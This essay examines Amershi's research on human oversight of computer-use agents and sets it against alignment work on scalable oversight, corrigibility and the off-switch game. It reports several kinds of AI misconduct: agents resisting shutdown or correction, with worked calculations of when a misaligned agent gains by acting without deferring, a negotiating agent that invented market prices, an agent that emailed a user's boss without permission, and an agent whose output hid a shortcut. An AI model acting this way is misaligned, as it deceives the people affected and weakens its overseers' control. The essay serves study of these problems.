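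The argument from agency is that people should make certain decisions themselves, even when an agent would choose equally well. Mozannar and colleagues state this as a belief and do little to develop it, and measuring completed tasks and usability can't settle it. Their interviews give it a little support. One participant took over the browser out of curiosity about something beyond the original task, and others wanted to enter sensitive information themselves. A better model wouldn't remove these motives. But the argument doesn't establish which decisions people need to keep, since someone might, for example, care a lot about choosing a holiday but not about who fills in the booking form.

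### Does Amershi put control above automation?

Amershi's team works on automation as well as human control. *Magentic-One* (2024), which she co-authored, presents the autonomous system that her team adapted into Magentic-UI. That system's Orchestrator directs four other agents, tracks their progress and recovers from errors. According to Microsoft, her team's systems also helped generate training data for Fara, a series of small models that operate a computer.

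Magentic-UI's designers aimed to interrupt the user "as little as possible", and they instructed the Orchestrator to try the other agents before asking the user for help. They also believe that running many tasks at once is one of the keys to making agents useful, even when each agent is worse than a person. Many participants wanted to use Magentic-UI that way, and one said that watching it the whole time "defeats the whole purpose".

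The Fara models have since moved further towards automation. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes a model that stops at "critical points", such as logging in or making a purchase, and hands control to the user. Fara1.5 can ask for approval and then complete the step itself. If the original request includes permission and all the necessary details, it submits a form without pausing, so the user may not see the completed form first. MagenticLite, the 2026 successor to Magentic-UI, still lets users take over and approve critical actions, but Microsoft Research adjusted the critical points so that they wouldn't block useful tasks such as filling in forms. MagenticLite also plans one step at a time, which may leave users less to check in advance. Amershi is not an author of the Fara-1.5 paper, so these choices are better evidence of her lab's direction than of her own views.

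Her work suggests that she wants agents to do most of a task while people can step in with little effort when it matters. She wanted something similar from CueFlik, which was supposed to let people train a useful classifier with a few clicks.

### The case against approval prompts

Two publications from 2026 argue that prompts and pause buttons don't by themselves give people effective oversight. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh say that users need to know what the agent can do, see clearly enough what it is doing, control how it works, and be able to intervene in time. They find that developers concentrate on intervention, partly because a confirmation prompt is easier to build than a usable account of what the agent has done. But a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it. In one study they mention, Magentic-One's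 five agents exchanged 90 messages to answer a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, and anyone checking the answer would have had to read a 7,230-word log.

Passi and Singh also observed a computational biology lab that tests agents. One agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. Its numbers were within the accepted range, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the researchers went through its steps, they found that it had used a single fly, which happened to be close to the average, to represent the whole group. Passi and Singh add that highly reliable agents can be harder to oversee because people become complacent. This complicates the first argument for human involvement, since people may get worse at catching errors as errors become rarer.

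Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". People who have to approve one prompt after another stop paying attention to them, which is called approval fatigue. Over time they also get less practice at the task itself and become worse at judging the agent's work. The evidence for this loss of skill comes largely from research into other kinds of automation, early studies of generative AI and users' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues also predict that if developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident plans that are easy to skim, because tired people approve those. Approval fatigue is less controversial. Microsoft researcher Yash Lara told VentureBeat that an interface like Magentic-UI is vital for letting users intervene while helping to avoid such fatigue.

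Mitchell and colleagues propose that users record their own judgment before they see the agent's, and review related actions in one batch. They also want employers to give reviewers breaks, have them regularly do the work without AI, and plant errors to see whether they notice.

Magentic-UI addresses part of this criticism. Its users can do much more than approve or pause. They can edit a plan before the agent starts, which gives them some of the control that Passi and Singh ask for, and the action guard saves them from approving every click. But the critics are right that users can't easily see what an agent has done, and some of the best evidence for this comes from Amershi's own team. Planning together may not solve the problem. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite an experiment in which involving users in planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

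The Magentic-UI studies can't show whether longer use would lead to approval fatigue or loss of skill, because participants were new to the system and used it for only an hour. Some of them already found the approvals excessive. Researchers could test this better by following people who have used an agent for months, planting errors in its work and counting how many they catch.

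## How does her position compare with alignment research on human oversight?

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend or value. Some alignment researchers worry about future systems that are far more capable than people and resist human control. Amershi doesn't seem to have said publicly what she thinks of this research or of catastrophic risk from AI, so a comparison has to rely mainly on papers she co-wrote.

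Those papers mostly treat alignment as something a user and an agent work out for a particular task. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal and colleagues leave safety, ethics and fairness out of scope. They use "common ground" to mean "operational alignments", such as agreement on what is currently true and what is likely to happen next. They also point out a weakness in preference training, in which people compare a model's answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. This aligns the model with a group's preferences, so it can miss what an individual wants. If most raters like detailed answers, someone who wants a single line may get three paragraphs. One remedy they suggest is to show users what the agent has inferred about their preferences and let them correct it.

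Some of their examples would be familiar to alignment researchers, though. In one, an agent planning a vacation on a budget emails the user's boss to ask for a raise, because more money would make for a better trip. The agent has understood the goal but pursues it in a way the user would never have allowed. Mozannar and colleagues go a little further and name "potentially misaligned actions" as a reason for human oversight. But they use "misaligned" broadly, to cover both an agent that buys something without approval and a simple misunderstanding that the user can clear up by editing the plan.

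### Scalable oversight and corrigibility

Both of these papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four co-authors described the problem of scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans an office. Its developers want its work to satisfy someone who inspected the office for hours, but nobody can spend hours on every training example. They have to train it with a quicker check, such as whether any dirt is visible, and the robot may then learn to remove only visible dirt. Researchers now use "scalable oversight" to mean methods of supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily judge unaided.

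One such method is to have AI help the judges. In the 2025 paper *Human-AI complementarity*, researchers at Google DeepMind tested this on fact-checking AI-written text. Combining human and AI ratings according to the AI's confidence gave better results than either alone. An AI assistant made the human raters more accurate, but they relied on it too much when it showed them its verdict, confidence and explanation. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence. This fits the earlier research on over-reliance, in which citing sources helped more than explaining answers.

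Corrigibility is a different problem. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong call a system corrigible if it cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention, even though a rational agent would by default have reason to resist. An agent can have such a reason even without a survival instinct, because it will usually achieve less of its goal if people switch it off or give it another one.

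Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't easily solve this. If the reward is too small, the agent still prefers to keep running, and if it is too large, the agent prefers to be shut down and may try to make that happen. Soares and his co-authors left the problem unsolved. They examined a way to make the agent indifferent between running and shutting down, but an indifferent agent has no reason to keep its shutdown mechanism working.

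| | Papers Amershi co-signed | Research on scalable oversight and corrigibility |
|---|---|---|
| Who oversees the system? | The user of a product | Usually a developer, an evaluator or someone rating output for training |
| What goes wrong? | The system makes an error, misunderstands the user or falls for an attack | The overseer can't judge the work, or the system has aims of its own |
| Where is the remedy? | Mostly in the interface | Mostly in training and evaluation |
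| Does the system accept correction? | Mostly assumed | The central question for corrigibility |

The contrast in the first row is becoming less sharp. Mozannar and colleagues want users to run many agents at once, and say the main limit is people's ability to oversee them all. This is close to the problem of scalable oversight, although the task may be as ordinary as ordering a pizza. A talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, *Measuring and Improving Human Agency in a World of AI Agents*, likewise treats overseeing many fast agents as part of keeping people "in the driver's seat".

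The difference is larger on the second row. When Amershi told Microsoft Research in 2020 that developers should plan for failure, her examples were mistakes such as a face recognition login letting the wrong person in. A password is a good fallback for that, but it isn't designed for a system working towards something its developers don't want.

The last row needs a qualification, because Magentic-UI doesn't rely entirely on the model's willingness to be corrected. Its action guard is part of the surrounding software. Within a task, though, corrections depend on the model. Three of the 12 participants in the user study were disappointed that Magentic-UI hadn't incorporated their changes to the plan, and one said "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Most likely, the model wasn't good enough at revising its plan, but a user would have trouble telling this apart from resistance.

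### The off-switch game

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell combined the two concerns in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In their model, an agent is uncertain whether the person it works for would want it to take a certain action. It can take the action at once, switch itself off, or defer to the person, who then either allows the action or switches the agent off.

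Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a perfect judge is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the judge allows the action only when it is good.

An agent that wants what the person wants will therefore defer. It gains from the off switch, because the person knows something it doesn't.

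Real people aren't perfect judges. If the person approves a bad action with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6 − 8*e*. In the Magentic-UI follow-up study, people accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers. They were judging finished answers rather than proposed actions, but if *e* were about that high, deferring would be worth only 2.3. If *e* were above 0.75, the agent would do better to switch itself off.

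Much of Amershi's research tries to help people notice when something is wrong, through editable plans, explanations and clearer logs. Passi and Singh raise the same problem when they object that a pause button doesn't help users who can't tell when to press it.

People can also make the opposite mistake and block a good action. If they do this with probability *f*, deferring is worth 6 − 8*e* − 6*f*. A warning that lowers *e* by 0.1 raises this value by 0.8, but if it also raises *f* by 0.1, it loses 0.6 of that gain, so it isn't enough to make users more suspicious of everything.

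Corrigibility researchers study whether the agent defers at all, and on this question the game is less reassuring. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 9.7. If the person never approves a bad action but blocks one good action in 20, deferring is worth about 9.4, so the agent would act without asking. That may be the right choice, but an agent that is wrongly confident would make it too.

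The calculation also assumes that the agent shares the person's aims. An agent with a different aim might value the action at +10 whether or not it harms the person. Acting immediately would give this agent 10, while deferring to a perfect judge would give it only 6. If the judge approved every bad action, deferring would also give it 10. Better human judgment therefore makes deferring more attractive to an agent that shares the person's aims, but less attractive to one that doesn't. Improving the interface is valuable when the aims match, but it can't replace corrigibility when they differ.

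### When the agent negotiates for the user

Amershi's team recently began studying a problem that a better interface can't easily fix. *SocialReasoning-Bench*, which Microsoft Research published in May 2026 with Amershi among its nine authors, tests whether agents serve the user's interests when they deal with someone who wants something else. In an earlier simulated marketplace, the team found that agents accepted the first proposal they received up to 93% of the time.

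The benchmark has two settings. In one, the agent arranges a meeting with another person's agent, which prefers exactly the times the user likes least. In the other, it buys a product from a seller agent. The user has a secret maximum price, the seller has a secret minimum below it, and the seller always opens above the user's maximum.

The agent is scored on two measures, both from 0 to 1. "Outcome optimality" is the share of the available value that the agent gets for the user. If the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept $60, a deal at $60 scores 1, a deal at $90 scores 0.25 and a deal at $100 scores 0. "Due diligence" is how often the agent does what a simple model of a competent negotiator would have done, such as checking the calendar before replying or making a counteroffer. The second measure is included because a careless agent can get a good deal by luck.

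Microsoft Research tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. All four almost always booked the meeting or closed the deal, but in the marketplace they won almost none of the available value. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly and got a poor price in 95% of the marketplace tasks. The other three usually bargained diligently but still got a poor price. The models did better at scheduling meetings, where they followed a careful process and got a good outcome in more than half of the tasks, though the average outcome was still below the midpoint.

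Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome helped only somewhat. GPT-5.4 gained the most, 0.21 on meetings and 0.12 in the marketplace, while GPT-4.1 barely improved.

An approval prompt wouldn't have solved this. A user asked to approve a $98 purchase can see that it is under their $100 limit, but not that the seller would have accepted $60, even if they read every message. The user needs an agent that pursues their interests when they can't check, which is much closer to what alignment researchers want.

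The team then changed the training. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), Hua, Huang and colleagues, including Amershi, blame a mismatch between how developers train general assistants and what a representative must do. Training rewards assistants for being open and agreeable, which is a handicap in a negotiation. Before training, the small model they used revealed its user's maximum price or budget in 62% of its opening messages as a buyer. They trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for the final outcome. Its score rose from 0.30 to 0.54 on meetings and from 0.17 to 0.84 in the marketplace, and the model almost stopped revealing the budget.

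These scores aren't comparable with the May results. GPT-4.1 scored near zero in the marketplace in May and 0.80 here, so the set-up evidently matters a lot. A newer general model, GPT-5.5, scored 0.99 without this training, which suggests that the weakness may shrink as models improve.

As a side effect of the training, the buyer in a related task based on Craigslist listings learned to support its offers with comparisons to market prices. It had no information about market prices, so it made some up. Hua and colleagues call this a limitation. It is also a small example of a standard alignment problem, since the reward measured the price and not whether the agent was honest. An agent can serve its user better while treating other people worse. Learning to hold firm against a seller also doesn't show that an agent will give way to its own user.

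### Attempts to join the two fields

HCI researchers were criticizing machine learning's idea of alignment before the word became fashionable, according to Jessica Hullman (2024), in *Who understands alignment anyway*, a post on a statistics blog. Others have tried to translate between the fields. Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023), in *AI Alignment in the Design of Interactive AI*, divide alignment into three parts that follow the steps of using a system:

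- *Specification alignment* means that the user can tell the system what they want.
- *Process alignment* means that the user can check, and if necessary control, how the system goes about it.
- *Evaluation support* means that the user can understand and verify the result.

Magentic-UI's editable plan, live browser and log of actions fit this scheme well. But Mozannar and colleagues found that the agent often did more within a step than the step's description implied, so a user could agree to the plan without knowing all that would happen. Under the scheme, this is a failure of process alignment. The scheme is about helping users get what they want from a system, and does not cover what to do about a system that resists correction.

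In a review of more than 400 papers, Hua Shen and her co-authors propose "bidirectional" alignment, which calls for researchers to study how people adapt to AI as well as how AI adapts to people. Microsoft lists the review on its research site. Amershi's work on mental models and appropriate reliance is largely about how people adapt to AI. One danger is that people can adapt to a bad system by putting up with it, when it would be more useful to learn when to distrust it.

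Shen later helped to present *Human-AI Alignment* (Shen, Gordon and colleagues, 2025), a tutorial at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Its programme covered human-in-the-loop AI alongside evaluation, oversight and a safety argument by Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers to warn of catastrophic risk. The fields still don't share a vocabulary. A reader of the online post for *Human-AI complementarity* asked for more translation between the jargon of AI and HCI, noting that it never used the term "active learning", a method Amershi criticized in 2014 for treating people as oracles.

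The same post argues for human involvement on grounds similar to those in the Magentic-UI paper. Human values keep changing, so even a very capable AI system is unlikely to work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them. This reason to keep consulting people would hold even if they were no better than AI at spotting errors.
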